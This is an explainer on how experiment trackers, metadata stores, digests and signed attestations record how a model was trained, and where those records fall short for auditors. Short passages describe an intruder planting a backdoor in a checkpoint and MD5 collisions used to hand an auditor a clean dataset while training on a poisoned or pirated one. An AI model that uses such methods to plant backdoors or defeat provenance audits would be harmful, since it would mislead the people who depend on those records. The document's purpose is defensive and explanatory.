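# Experiment Trackers and ML Metadata Stores as Records of How a Model Was Trained

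## Experiment trackers, metadata stores and signed provenance

An experiment tracker is software that a machine-learning program calls during training to log its initial settings, code version and measurements, and the files it reads and writes. A metadata store is a related tool, a database that records the steps in a data-processing pipeline and the files each step read and wrote. Engineers adopted both to debug their models and compare attempts, but the records are often the fullest account of how a model was made, and auditors, customers and new team members come to rely on them.

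A training program repeatedly reads a batch of data, measures the model's error and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). At intervals it saves the weights to disk as a checkpoint, and one of those checkpoints eventually becomes the released model. The file contains billions of numbers and almost no information about the data or settings used to produce them. A team may train dozens of variants before choosing one, so it needs a record of how it trained each one. Each execution of the training code is called a run, and so is the experiment tracker's record of it.

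With a few added lines, a training script can log its runs to MLflow, an open-source tracker, which stores the entries in local files or on a server. The team can then compare several runs side by side on a web page. According to *ML Experiment Tracking and Model Registry*, an engineering reference page, a run contains parameters such as the learning rate, metrics such as the error at each step, editable tags that may include the code's commit identifier, a reference to the input data, and artifacts, which are the files that the run reads or writes.

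A metadata store focuses on recording the links between files. TensorFlow's *ML Metadata*, the guide to Google's store of that name, describes a database with an entry for each artifact, an entry for each execution of a pipeline step, and an "event" for each time an execution used or produced an artifact. This network of artifacts and executions is called the lineage graph. An engineer can follow the events backward from a model to find the data it trained on, or forward from a dataset found to be bad to find every model that needs a warning label.

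In the guide's worked example, the training program writes every entry about its own run. It registers a dataset by its path, opens an execution marked as running, declares the dataset as its input and the saved model as its output, and marks the execution as complete. If the program reads a different folder from the one it declared, nothing in the store will show it.

### Who built the tools, and for what

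Lukas Biewald, Chris Van Pelt and Shawn Lewis founded Weights & Biases, which makes the commercial tracker of the same name, in 2017. According to the company's *About us* page, it began with a tracker developed to help build models at OpenAI, where Biewald had been an intern. In his essay *Why I Started Weights & Biases*, Biewald wrote that programmers can usefully compare two versions of ordinary code line by line, but that comparing the files of two versions of a model is uninformative, because every bit is likely to differ even when the model's behavior has barely changed. He added that practitioners found it very hard to reproduce even their own work.

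Databricks, a data-processing company, released an alpha version of MLflow on June 5, 2018. Zaharia and Simeone (2018) reported in *Introducing MLflow* that customers repeatedly told the company they had trouble telling which parameters, code and data had gone into an experiment, and often could not get the same code to work again. Facebook, Google and Uber had already built internal machine learning platforms, but each was tied to its owner's infrastructure and supported only a small set of algorithms or a single library. Google's platform was TensorFlow Extended (TFX). Its ML Metadata component keeps the records, and other systems can use it without TFX.

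None of these founding accounts mentions a skeptical outsider. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), which reviews such systems alongside its own study of pipelines, gives two reasons for tracking metadata: to coordinate workflow steps and to help people reproduce models. The ML Metadata guide's closest approach to an auditor's concern is its suggestion that teams use lineage to enforce their data-retention plans. The purpose matters for anyone who later treats a run as evidence, because a record can be good enough for debugging despite gaps and edits that an auditor could not accept.

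Databricks gave up sole ownership of MLflow in June 2020, when it moved the project to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. MLflow then had more than 2 million downloads a month (Linux Foundation, 2020). The package page of MLflow 3.18.0, from November 2026, gives over 60 million and now advertises tools for AI agents ahead of tools for training. The cloud provider CoreWeave (2025) announced on May 5, 2025 that it had completed its purchase of Weights & Biases, which names OpenAI, NVIDIA and Cohere among its users. One company can now supply both the machines that execute a run and the record of that run. *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases* (Riley, 2026) reported that CoreWeave added an agent meant to automate AI research inside the product in June 2026. ML Metadata remains a Google project, and its repository (Google, *ML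 Metadata*) still carries a warning that releases before version 1.0 may break compatibility. Neptune, a tracker built for very large training runs, closed as a separate service in March 2026, a few months after OpenAI bought it.

### Why nobody can check a model by rebuilding it

Ordinary software can be checked without relying on anyone's notes, by comparing digests. A digest is a short value computed from a file's contents. The most common digest function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same file by comparing 64 characters, however large it is.

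Suppose a user doubts that a compiled program came from its published source code. If the project supports reproducible builds, compiling the same source in the same build environment gives bit-for-bit identical output, so the user can compile the source again and compare digests. A mismatch reveals tampering, regardless of who did the original build or what they recorded about it.

Training does not allow this. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, name three sources of variation: the order in which a GPU schedules its work, the rounding of floating-point numbers, and the choices that a training framework makes internally among equivalent operations. Rounding is the least obvious of them. Computers store such numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic,

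(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0,

because −99,999,999 has no exact 32-bit form and rounds to −100,000,000. A GPU adds up thousands of partial results, and the order can vary from one execution to the next. The sums then differ in their last digits, the next training step starts from slightly different weights, and the differences compound. Two runs of one procedure on one set of machines end with different weights. The two models may behave almost identically, but a single differing bit is enough to give them unrelated digests.

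Cesarano and Monperrus illustrate the consequence with an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training cluster and produces a checkpoint with a hidden backdoor. A cautious customer repeats the training on clean machines and gets a different digest. The mismatch is no evidence of tampering, because a checkpoint without the backdoor would also have failed to match.

From this, they argue that the tracker has a special standing. Running a build again can, at least in principle, replace a compiled program's build log, but the history of a training run is irreplaceable because no later run will retrace it. They conclude that the tracker's record is "the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint came to be."

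The premise is sound for the way people ordinarily train large models, but the conclusion needs some care, especially the word "authoritative." Nobody can regenerate the record or test it by rebuilding the model. The record could still be wrong even though it is the only one, and Cesarano and Monperrus themselves hold that current trackers capture only part of the lineage graph.

"Only" is also a little too strong, because job schedulers and storage systems keep their own logs. Some parts of a pipeline, such as data preprocessing and the conversion of a finished model to another format, give identical output each time. Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking those parts by digest, so that only the training step has to rely on a record. Researchers have also begun to build other kinds of evidence into training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a system that computes a compact fingerprint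 of the weights at every update and adds it to a signed chain, so that an outsider can check what data went into a model without trusting whoever trained it. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. *SciCheck* (2026) addresses a weakness in earlier tamper-evident systems for scientific work, which assume that people can fully specify every task before it runs. It combines a fixed blueprint for the training task, a judge model and a commitment to the checkpoint after each pass through the data.

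Both systems have to be in place before the first training step, so they can't help with a checkpoint trained last year in the usual way. For such a checkpoint, the argument of Cesarano and Monperrus holds almost fully.

### Three questions to ask of a run

For example, a team might fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters, continuing its training on a smaller, more specialized dataset. The run lasts 4,000 steps on eight NVIDIA H100 data-center GPUs. Each step processes 524,288 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read text, for a total of about 2.1 billion. The training script logs to a tracker, and the record links one input dataset to one output checkpoint. At two bytes per weight, the checkpoint takes up about 14 gigabytes.

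Some months later, someone outside the team receives the checkpoint and the tracker's page for the run, and has to decide how far to rely on that page. That depends on whether the record is complete, whether it was true when the script wrote it, and whether it has changed since.

Whether a training record is complete depends on what the reader wants to know. The record names a dataset, but a fine-tuned model inherits most of its abilities from its starting weights, which the record may identify exactly, name loosely, or omit. It may also omit events around the run, such as earlier attempts that the team discarded. Cesarano and Monperrus would also put policy decisions in the lineage graph, including the safety thresholds and benchmark gates that determined which candidate shipped, because changing a threshold can put a different model into production even if the training inputs stay the same.

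An entry can be false when it is logged without anyone lying. Suppose the training script logs the batch size from a configuration file, but a command-line option overrides that file. The run's page then shows 524,288 tokens per step when the GPUs processed half as many, and everyone on the team believes the page. A dishonest team could produce the same entry on purpose, and the two records would look identical.

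An entry that was accurate when recorded can later become wrong. Someone might rely on memory and change a tag incorrectly, replace the dataset file without changing its path, or edit the database to hide something embarrassing.

A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. *AcroMELD* (2026), a paper on recovering fillable forms from PDF files, shows how thoroughly a team can address the question of later change. The identity of its training run binds together the data index, the starting checkpoint, the full configuration and a digest of the code. Each checkpoint includes those values, and further digests tie the final report to the checkpoint that produced the results. According to the paper, this prevents a reported checkpoint from drifting unnoticed from its registered data and code, but does not make the experiment correct.

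### Signatures, attestations and logs

A digest lets someone detect a changed file only if they already have the correct digest from a source they trust. An intruder who can alter both a checkpoint and the web page that lists its digest can make the two match. A digital signature addresses this problem. The signer computes the signature from a private key and the document's digest, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to confirm that the signature fits that exact document. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered version. A valid signature shows which key signed which bytes, but not whether what they state is true.

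An attestation is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact. In SLSA's *Software attestations*, an outer envelope carries the signature, and a statement inside it ties the claim to particular artifacts. The *Statement layer specification* from in-toto gives this statement four fields: its type, a list of subjects, the type of the claim, and the claim itself, which the specification calls the predicate. Each subject is listed by name and digest. Only the digest reliably identifies the artifact, since anyone can give another file the same name. For the fine-tuned model, the subject would be the 14-gigabyte checkpoint and its SHA-256 value, and the predicate might give the dataset, code version and settings.

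*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a signed record as a pair, A = (R, σ), where R is the record of an execution and σ = Sign(Hash(R)) is the signature over its digest. To get a false record past verification, a cheat would have to forge a signature or find two records with the same digest, and the probability of either is practically zero. This guarantee is strong, but "false" here means only that the record differs from what an observer recorded while the experiment ran. In the paper's scheme, the observer belongs to a separate attestation service. If the training script writes R and its own team signs it, the signature still shows that the record hasn't changed since it was signed, but the record is only the team's own account of what it did.

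The holder of a signing key can later sign a different statement and quietly withdraw the first. A transparency log mostly prevents this. It is a public or shared list that accepts only additions, built so that its operator cannot rewrite old entries unnoticed. Once a statement is in the log, a replacement appears as a second entry and the original remains.

PyPI, the package index from which Python programmers download MLflow, lists a SHA-256 digest for each of the two files in MLflow version 3.18.0. It also shows an attestation for each file, signed by the build service GitHub Actions and verified by PyPI on November 3, 2026, with a link to a transparency log. Users can therefore confirm that the tracker came from its proper publisher, but the signatures do not cover any runs they later log with it.

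in-toto and SLSA are the two dominant frameworks for this kind of work. in-toto, which began at the NYU Tandon School of Engineering, defines a general format for signed statements. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, moved it to its highest maturity level in April 2025 (CNCF, 2025). SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines increasingly strict levels for how an organization builds software, currently 1 to 3 for the build itself. It also recommends a format for provenance, the record of which inputs, code and process produced an artifact. The format has set fields for what went into a build and which platform ran it. SLSA's introduction compares the framework to food-safety rules that make an ingredient label credible.

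Both frameworks were developed for compiled software, but people have begun to apply them to models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the claims that could be made in this form about a training run: data, code, software environment, hyperparameters, hardware, and run details such as start time and a checksum of the logs. A tracker already collects most of this information. In the paper, the claims are issued as in-toto attestations bound to the model's digest, so a user can confirm that the claims are about the file they downloaded.

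Verifying signed provenance does not confirm that the signer is honest. SLSA explicitly does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software. Cesarano and Monperrus make the same point about training. They argue that the frameworks shift trust from the artifact to whoever attests to it, and that an intruder who controls the training environment can obtain valid provenance for a poisoned model.

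## What a tracker records about a training run

MLflow and Weights & Biases are libraries that run inside the training program, so they can record some facts automatically, such as the script's name, the type of machine and the version of the code. They cannot identify which of the program's variables is the learning rate, or which of the files it opens hold training data. The engineer has to log those facts or use a training library that the tracker supports. The tracker records other items, including copies of the code, only if someone has changed a setting. Two teams can therefore use the same tracker for the same kind of run and end up with very different records.

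A tracker usually records the version of the code as a commit in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. A commit is a saved snapshot of a repository, the folder whose history Git keeps, and Git identifies it by a hash computed from its contents. Anyone with the hash and a copy of the repository can retrieve that snapshot, but a commit that the engineer never uploaded from a laptop may exist only there. The engineer may also have edited the code since the last commit, in which case the code that runs differs from the snapshot. Programmers call a repository with uncommitted changes "dirty."

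### MLflow

Suppose the fine-tuning script from the running example logs to MLflow. Each parameter is a name and a value, both stored as text, so the batch size appears as the string "524288". MLflow stores each metric as a series of numbers, each with a time and a step number. If the script logs its error at every step, the result is a curve of 4,000 points. The script supplies the step numbers, which can be negative, out of order or full of gaps. If the script leaves them out, MLflow sets them to 0. A jump from step 1,900 to 2,100 could mean that the job crashed or only that the script logged irregularly.

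MLflow automatically sets a few tags, including the name of the script or notebook and the commit hash (`mlflow.source.git.commit`). According to its guide to Git-based versioning, MLflow also captures the branch and the repository's address during runs.

MLflow omits the commit tag when the code is not in a Git repository, according to its current documentation for traces (records of calls to an AI application). This can easily happen by accident on a cluster, where a job may copy the script into a container (a sealed package of a program and the software it needs) without the hidden folder where Git keeps its history. Notebook runs usually lack the tag too, because MLflow looks for a repository around the file that started the Python process, and for a notebook that file belongs to the notebook software. Older runs may lack the tag for another reason, since MLflow's early documentation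 listed the commit only for code launched as an MLflow Project, a packaged format with a declared entry point.

If the repository is dirty, meaning it has uncommitted changes, the commit tag still gives the last commit, and an ordinary training run has no tag to warn the reader. MLflow 3.4 introduced a function, `enable_git_model_versioning`, that records the branch, the commit, whether the repository is dirty, and the uncommitted changes. MLflow marks it as experimental and intends it for language-model applications and agents. It links their traces to a version of the application but does nothing for a training run. It also starts a new version only when the branch, the commit or the dirty state changes, so two different sets of edits on top of the same commit would count as one version. For a training run, the simplest remedy is to save the output of `git diff HEAD` to a file and log the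 file as an artifact.

Autologging saves the engineer some of this work. A call to `mlflow.autolog()` at the top of the script makes MLflow log parameters, metrics and models from the training libraries it supports. According to MLflow's older documentation, autologging for PyTorch Lightning, a library that wraps the training loop in a standard function, recorded the training and validation loss, the optimizer's name, the learning rate and the finished model. The same documentation states that MLflow did not log parameters the user had left at their default values, and that if a program used several optimizers, it logged the settings of only the first. It did not support PyTorch programs written without Lightning. Coverage changes from release to release, so someone judging a run should look up the rules for the versions the team had installed.

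The missing defaults matter most to an outsider. If the script never mentions weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights toward zero during training, the optimizer still uses some value for it. To recover that value, the reader has to find the library's default, which may differ between versions, so the reader also needs to know which version the run used.

When MLflow saves a model in its own format, it adds files that list the packages needed to load the model. It doesn't add this list when a script writes its own checkpoint and logs it as an ordinary file. Since version 3, a model saved in MLflow's format also has its own entry, called a logged model, with metadata and artifacts separate from those of the run that produced it. A reader who looks only at the run's page can miss information stored in that entry.

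To record a dataset, the script has to call `log_input`, which saves a description of the data and its source but not the data itself. For Spark, a system for processing large datasets, MLflow's autologging can write each data source's path, version and format into a tag without this call. It writes the tag in the background, and according to the older documentation a very short run can end before the tag arrives. MLflow records the starting weights of a fine-tuned model only if the script logs them, and processor and GPU use over time only if the user turns on system metrics logging.

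### Weights & Biases

With Weights & Biases, the script passes its settings in a dictionary called the config when it starts the run. The tracker also records details of the machine, such as the operating system, Python version and GPU type, and samples how heavily the program uses the hardware. For the fine-tuning run, a reader could see that the machine had H100s without relying on anything the engineer typed.

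A run's config can be an unreliable record of how the model was trained. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide for researchers at Harvard, gives an example config with a learning rate, batch size, optimizer, number of passes through the data, random seed and dataset version. The engineer chose to include each of these values. "Dataset version: v3" is a label, and nothing connects it to the files that the program read. The guide advises researchers to log any value that affects the result instead of leaving it implicit in the code, since readers can't search or compare values that are missing from the config.

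When a run starts inside a Git repository, Weights & Biases automatically records the commit but by default does not save the code itself, according to its *Save and diff code*. Setting `save_code=True` saves the main script, while calling `log_code` saves every Python file in the current folder and its subfolders, or a selection the user specifies. The `code_dir` setting does the same as `log_code` automatically and also saves `requirements.txt` and `Dockerfile`, which describe the software environment.

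In Weights & Biases, code saving is off by default for every team. A team administrator can turn it on unless the organization's administrator has blocked it for everyone. The Kempner Institute points out that a script set to save its code will not upload a snapshot until an administrator has allowed it. An auditor who reads `save_code=True` in a script should therefore still check that the run has a code artifact.

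Weights & Biases can also save uncommitted changes in a file named `diff.patch` or `diff_<sha>.patch`, but its documentation has been inconsistent about when it does so. An earlier version of *Save and diff code* lists only the commit hash as saved by default and does not mention the file. The newer version says that Weights & Biases creates a patch "when you log code" in a repository with staged or unstaged changes. Together they suggest that the patch comes with code saving and is not part of the default record, but it is unclear whether a call to `log_code` is necessary or `save_code=True` is enough. A team can check its own version of the software by changing a line without committing it, starting a short run and looking for the file.

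On this reading, a missing patch is only weak evidence that the repository was clean, since code saving may never have been turned on. A patch may also be incomplete, because Git doesn't count a new file as a change until someone adds it to the repository. If an engineer wrote a new data-loading module and never added it, the patch would show the line that imports the module but not the module itself. `code_dir` would include the new file, since it copies Python files whether or not Git tracks them.

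Weights & Biases records notebooks better than MLflow does. A notebook consists of short blocks of code, called cells, that the user can execute in any order, edit and execute again, so the final document may differ from what the computer executed. When a user opens a run inside a notebook, Weights & Biases installs a hook that saves the code of each cell as it was executed in that session, along with any output shown through the notebook's display function. When it can, it also saves the latest version of the notebook, but the session history is better evidence of what was executed if the two differ.

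#### Seeds, packages and data

Training programs use random numbers to shuffle data, among other things, and a seed fixes the sequence of numbers. The seed is easy to log, but people can easily overestimate its value. The example code in the Kempner guide has to seed four generators: one in Python, one in the numerical library NumPy, and two in PyTorch, for the processor and for the GPUs. A config with the entry "seed: 42" does not show how many of them the script seeded. A fixed seed also does not remove the variation between runs on GPUs, and the guide warns that results can also change with the GPU model, the library versions and the number of processes. For this reason, the fine-tuning run's eight GPUs belong in the record as much as its seed.

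A commit covers the team's own code but not the packages the code imports. Weights & Biases usually saves a list of the installed Python packages. The Kempner guide recommends also storing the file from which the team built its environment, such as `uv.lock` or `environment.yml`, as an artifact of the run.

A tracker can also record datasets and checkpoints as artifacts. A script can upload a dataset or, if it is too large, log a reference that holds only metadata such as its path and checksum. When a later script calls `use_artifact` on "training-data:v3", it fetches that version, and the tracker adds the link to the run's lineage. The same call works for the starting weights. If the script instead opens the dataset by its path, as most scripts do until someone sets up lineage tracking, the tracker records no link.

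A single run can include more than one execution. If a job stops halfway, a new process can pass the old run's identifier to the tracker and continue logging to the same page. This is useful for long jobs on shared clusters, but the engineer may have fixed a bug or moved to another machine between executions.

### ML Metadata

ML Metadata provides a database, a fixed way to describe a pipeline, and functions for writing entries, but another program has to call those functions to record anything. The database explicitly represents connections that a tracker often leaves the reader to infer.

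Besides artifacts, executions and events, TensorFlow's guide describes types and contexts. Types let users define the properties of an artifact or execution. A context groups related artifacts and executions, for example everything from one experiment or pipeline run, and can hold information they share, such as the project's name or a commit identifier.

The fine-tuning example might have two steps, one that cuts raw documents into tokens and one that trains. Their events would look like this:

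| Execution | Event | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 1, tokenization | input | 11, raw documents |
| 1, tokenization | output | 12, tokenized dataset |
| 2, fine-tuning | input | 12, tokenized dataset |
| 2, fine-tuning | input | 13, starting weights |
| 2, fine-tuning | output | 14, checkpoint |

As a graph, the raw documents lead to tokenization, then to the tokenized dataset, then to fine-tuning, and finally to the checkpoint, with the starting weights joining at the fine-tuning step. To trace any artifact *a* backward, a program finds its parents:

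parents(*a*) = { *b* : some execution has *a* as an output and *b* as an input }

The checkpoint, artifact 14, has only one output event, which belongs to execution 2. That execution's inputs are artifacts 12 and 13, so the checkpoint's parents are the tokenized dataset and the starting weights. Tracing artifact 12 the same way leads through execution 1 to the raw documents. Artifact 13 has no output event, so its history can't be traced further in the graph. The graph looks the same whether the team downloaded the starting weights from another company or trained them itself in a run that nobody recorded.

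TensorFlow's *Better ML Engineering with ML Metadata* performs this search on a small model that sorts penguins into three species. The tutorial starts with a production model that is making mistakes, traces it back to the trained model it came from and then to the training data, and finally looks up the execution that trained it. The tutorial's query accepts only events of type "input" and "output", while the worked example in TensorFlow's guide writes events of type "declared input" and "declared output". Anyone who reused the query on a store filled like the guide's example would find no parents, even though all the links are there.

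Whether a store records the settings and the code version depends on whoever designed its entries. In the guide's worked example, the execution for the training step has only one property, its state. A store built on that pattern would show which dataset went into a model but not the learning rate. TFX automates more of this. In the penguin tutorial, it packages the training code before the code runs, and the package's version number includes a 64-character hexadecimal value, the length of a SHA-256 digest.

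ML Metadata can write to a SQLite, MySQL or PostgreSQL database. Unless someone configures its server to do so, the server uses a temporary in-memory database for each request and keeps nothing between calls.

#### Whether ML Metadata has a future

Google still maintains ML Metadata. Its package page lists version 1.21.0, with builds for Python 3.10 to 3.13. TensorFlow's *TFX 1.21.0 Release* adds support for a variant without ZetaSQL, the component that interprets database queries. When ZetaSQL is missing, TFX now searches the lineage graph with its own Python code.

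The maintainers of Kubeflow Pipelines, by contrast, plan to remove ML Metadata. Kubeflow Pipelines is an open-source system that runs each step of a machine-learning pipeline in its own container on a cluster, and it has been one of ML Metadata's main users. Google Cloud announced that version 2 of Kubeflow Pipelines required ML Metadata, which had previously been optional. According to Kubeflow's meeting notes, deprecating ML Metadata was on the agenda in November 2025. In January 2026 the maintainers decided to create version 2.16 just before merging the change that removes ML Metadata, and they listed the removal of the lineage graph among their plans for version 3.0.

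Kubeflow Pipelines 2.16 still depends on ML Metadata. Kubeflow's 26.03.1 release, which includes Pipelines 2.16.1, raises the size limit for ML Metadata messages to 100 megabytes, and the notes for 2.16.1 include a fix for duplicate entries in the store. Kubeflow's Model Registry, a catalog of finished models, already dropped ML Metadata in the 1.11 release.

MLflow is likely to benefit. In October 2025 a Kubeflow maintainer proposed changes to MLflow that would let Kubeflow recommend it for experiment tracking, and Kubeflow now has a plugin that logs pipeline runs to MLflow. According to Kubeflow's *MLflow Plugin Configuration*, the runs go to an experiment named "KFP-Default" unless the user chooses another. Weights & Biases' *Kubeflow Pipelines (kfp)* describes a similar connection that requires a version of Kubeflow's Python package below 2.0.0. Someone who receives a lineage graph from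 Kubeflow today should ask which version produced it, and a team that plans to upgrade should first find out what will happen to its existing graphs.

### Recording from outside the script

Kubeflow Pipelines is an orchestrator, a program that starts each step of a pipeline, passes in its inputs and collects its outputs. Because the orchestrator handles the steps, inputs and outputs itself, it can record them without any logging calls in the training script.

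Kubeflow writes to ML Metadata through a code library documented on pkg.go.dev. For each pipeline step, Kubeflow creates an execution with the step's name, its input parameters and the identifiers of its input artifacts. The execution also has fields for the container image (the file from which the cluster starts the container) and the pod (the cluster's unit for running containers). When the step ends, Kubeflow adds the output parameters, the output artifacts and the final state. Another field identifies any earlier execution whose results the pipeline reused. If that field has a value, the step may not have trained anything in this pipeline run, and the earlier execution would then be the record of the actual training.

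In the fine-tuning run, a script that logs to a tracker can record anything its author thinks of, including the error at each of the 4,000 steps, but it won't record the dataset if the author forgets to log it. An orchestrator records the dataset every time, provided that the team has declared it as an input to the training step, but it doesn't record what happens inside the step. If the script downloads a second dataset from the internet halfway through, or sets the learning rate in a line of code instead of taking it as a parameter, the orchestrator's record won't show it.

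The container image is also an incomplete record. It fixes most of the software that the step used, which is more than a commit does, but it omits any packages that the step installs as it starts. An image's name also gives little indication of which code is inside, unless the team builds images from known commits and records which commit each image came from.

An orchestrator and a tracker are both useful because the orchestrator gives better evidence about which files went into a step, while the tracker gives better evidence about what the training program did with them. A team that runs both should tag the tracker's run with the pipeline run's identifier so that a reader can match the two records.

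Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for training models, records code when the engineer submits the job. It uploads the files needed for training and, if they come from a Git repository, stores the repository's address, the branch and the commit. It also stores a property named `azureml.git.dirty`, which is true if there are uncommitted changes. An MLflow training run lacks this explicit warning. The flag does not contain the changes, but a reader can find them by comparing the uploaded files with the commit.

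The flag comes from the command `git status --porcelain .`, which, unlike a patch, detects new files that nobody has added to Git, unless Git has been told to ignore them. However, the final dot limits the check to the current folder and its subfolders. If the training script imports shared code from a neighboring folder, an edit to that code leaves the flag at false. When Git is not installed on the engineer's computer, or the files are not in a repository, Azure stores none of these properties, so a missing flag does not mean the repository was clean.

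### What each tool captures

The table covers a training script that logs to MLflow or Weights & Biases, and a training step that Kubeflow Pipelines 2.16 records in ML Metadata. "By hand" means the entry exists only if the engineer wrote code to log it.

| Item | MLflow | Weights & Biases | ML Metadata with Kubeflow Pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Commit, if the script is in a Git repository | Commit, if in a Git repository; copies of files if code saving is on | Container image; commit by hand |
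| Uncommitted changes | By hand | Patch file, with code saving | No separate entry; the image may contain them |
| Settings | By hand, or autologging for supported libraries | By hand, in the config | Automatic for parameters passed to the step |
| Packages | Listed with models saved in MLflow's format | List of Python packages, usually automatic; environment file by hand | Most are in the image |
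| Hardware | Usage over time, with a setting | Automatic | Name of the pod; GPU type by hand |
| Random seed | By hand | By hand | Only if passed to the step as a parameter |
| Data | By hand; automatic for Spark with autologging | By hand, with `use_artifact` | Automatic for declared inputs |
| Parent model | By hand | By hand, with `use_artifact` | Automatic if declared as an input |

An engineer gets the fullest record in MLflow by committing all changes, starting the script from inside the repository, and turning on both autologging and system metrics. The script should log its complete settings, including the seed and any values left at their defaults, after combining the configuration file with any command-line options. It should also call `log_input` for the dataset, log the name and digest of the starting weights, and attach the package list and the output of `git diff HEAD` as artifacts.

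In Weights & Biases, an administrator first has to allow code saving. The script can then open its run with `save_code=True` and `code_dir` set to the project's top folder, because the usual value, a single dot, means whatever folder the script started in. The script should put every setting and the seed in the config, and fetch the dataset and the starting weights through `use_artifact` with an explicit version number instead of "latest."

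ML Metadata is most useful to a Kubeflow team when the team declares the dataset and starting weights as inputs of the training step, passes the settings and seed as parameters, and builds the code and all packages into the image. The MLflow plugin can add the training curves, which the pipeline does not record on its own.

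## Identifying the exact dataset and model

Suppose an auditor has the page for the fine-tuning run and a folder of files that the team calls its training data. The auditor can use a recorded digest, but not a path or a label such as "training-data:v3", to confirm that these are the right files. The digest must cover all the data, and nobody must be able to construct a different file with the same digest. Many digests in run records fail one of these conditions but look much like digests that meet both.

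### Collisions and substitutions

There are more possible files than possible digests, so some different files must have the same digest, which is called a collision. A good digest function makes collisions too hard to find in practice. The difficulty depends on which files an attacker can choose.

If a hash function has no flaws, an attacker can match the digest of a given file only by trying other files until one fits, which takes about 2ⁿ tries for an n-bit digest. Finding a collision, meaning any two files with the same digest, takes only about the square root of that number, because each new file could match any of the earlier ones. MD5, an older function that many trackers still use, produces 128-bit digests. If it had no flaws, matching a given file would take about 3 × 10³⁸ tries and finding a collision about 2 × 10¹⁹.

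Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published MD5 collisions in 2004, and an ordinary laptop can now produce one in seconds. Researchers later learned to take two different files of their choosing and add a few computed bytes to each so that the digests match. But nobody has found a practical way to make a different file with the same MD5 digest as one that someone else made.

A dishonest team needs only a collision, because it makes both files. It could prepare two datasets with the same MD5 digest, one clean and one full of pirated books, then train on the pirated books, log the digest and give the auditor the clean dataset, which would match the record. The bytes added to create the collision have to go where a data loader will ignore them, which is easier in a format with comments or unused fields than in plain text.

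An intruder who wants to replace an honest team's dataset has a harder task, because the replacement must match a digest the team has already logged. MD5 still prevents this substitution unless the intruder also supplied the original. For example, a data vendor could create a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same MD5 digest, deliver the harmless file, and swap in the poisoned one after the team logs the digest. SHA-256 makes all of these attacks impractical, since the best known way to find a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ tries.

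### Files stored in Weights & Biases

When a script logs an artifact, Weights & Biases writes a manifest that lists each file with its digest, according to the company's *W&B Artifacts Overview*. Its *Class wandb.Artifact* adds that nobody can change the manifest after the artifact is logged. The artifact as a whole also has a digest. If this digest matches the latest version's, logging the artifact again does nothing. Otherwise, Weights & Biases creates a new version with the next number.

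The default algorithm is MD5, so these digests protect against an intruder's substitution but not against a dishonest team. A script can choose XXH128 instead, which is built for speed and is not a cryptographic hash. It also produces 128 bits, so two files are extremely unlikely to share a digest by accident, and a matching digest is good evidence that a file has not been damaged in transit. It is poor evidence that the file has not been replaced, because nobody claims that XXH128 can withstand a deliberate attack.

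If a collection (the series of versions under one name) already uses MD5, an artifact added to it also uses MD5, even if the script specifies XXH128. An auditor should therefore read the algorithm from the artifact, which records it as a property, instead of relying on the script.

A user can check a copy of an artifact by calling its `verify()` method, which computes a digest for every file in a folder, compares the results with the manifest, and raises an error if they don't match. In versions of the software before 0.29.0, `verify()` always fails on XXH128 artifacts, so a failure there does not indicate tampering.

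The manifest may also differ from the data a training script actually read. The `download()` method leaves files already in the destination folder as they are, so a script that reads the whole folder may pick up leftovers from an earlier version. Weights & Biases advises users to delete the folder first if they want an exact match. A script can call `use_artifact` without downloading anything, which Weights & Biases describes as a way to build the lineage graph. The graph then links the run to an artifact with correct digests, even though the script may have read its data from somewhere else.

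### Files stored elsewhere

Large datasets often stay in cloud storage, and the tracker records only a reference to them. The value used as a reference's "digest" depends on the kind of address. The table compares Weights & Biases with Trackio, Hugging Face's tracker. The Trackio column is based on Hugging Face's *Artifacts*.

| Location of the file | Digest in Weights & Biases | Digest in Trackio |
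|---|---|---|
| Local or shared disk | Checksum of the file | SHA-256 |
| Web address | ETag from the server | ETag, or the address itself if there is none |
| Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage, Azure | Checksum from the storage service | Whatever the team's own add-on code returns, often an ETag |
| Hugging Face's site | Hash of the address | SHA-256, or Git's identifier for the file |
| Any address, with `checksum=False` | None for the contents; only the location counts | The address itself |

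An ETag is a label that a web server attaches to the current version of a file so that browsers can tell whether their saved copy is out of date. The server's operator decides how to compute it, and it need not depend on the file's contents, so an auditor usually can't use it to check a copy of the file received on a disk. On Amazon S3, the ETag of a small file is often its MD5 digest, but users must upload anything over 5 gigabytes in parts, and the ETag then depends on how the uploader divided the file. Identical copies of the 14-gigabyte checkpoint from the fine-tuning run could therefore have different ETags in different buckets.

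Cloud storage can provide a better identifier. If the owner of an S3 bucket has turned on versioning, S3 keeps the old file when someone overwrites it and gives each version its own identifier. Weights & Biases records that identifier, so a reader with access to the bucket can fetch the exact version for as long as the owner keeps it.

With `checksum=False`, Weights & Biases records a folder's address but not the files inside it. If someone replaces every file, the address stays the same and the tracker creates no new version. Two runs trained on different data would then appear in the lineage graph with the same input. Weights & Biases gives conflicting advice about this setting. It strongly recommends checksums because they allow automatic validation, but two sentences later it recommends `checksum=False` for reference objects. A team should leave checksums on if it expects anyone to rely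 on its record.

The same weakness affects any type of address that Weights & Biases doesn't support, because it then records a hash of the address as the digest. This hash looks like a digest of the contents, and the main clue that it isn't one is the blank size next to it. Trackio's fallback is easier to recognize because it puts the address itself in the digest field. Trackio also issues a warning when it can't obtain a checksum.

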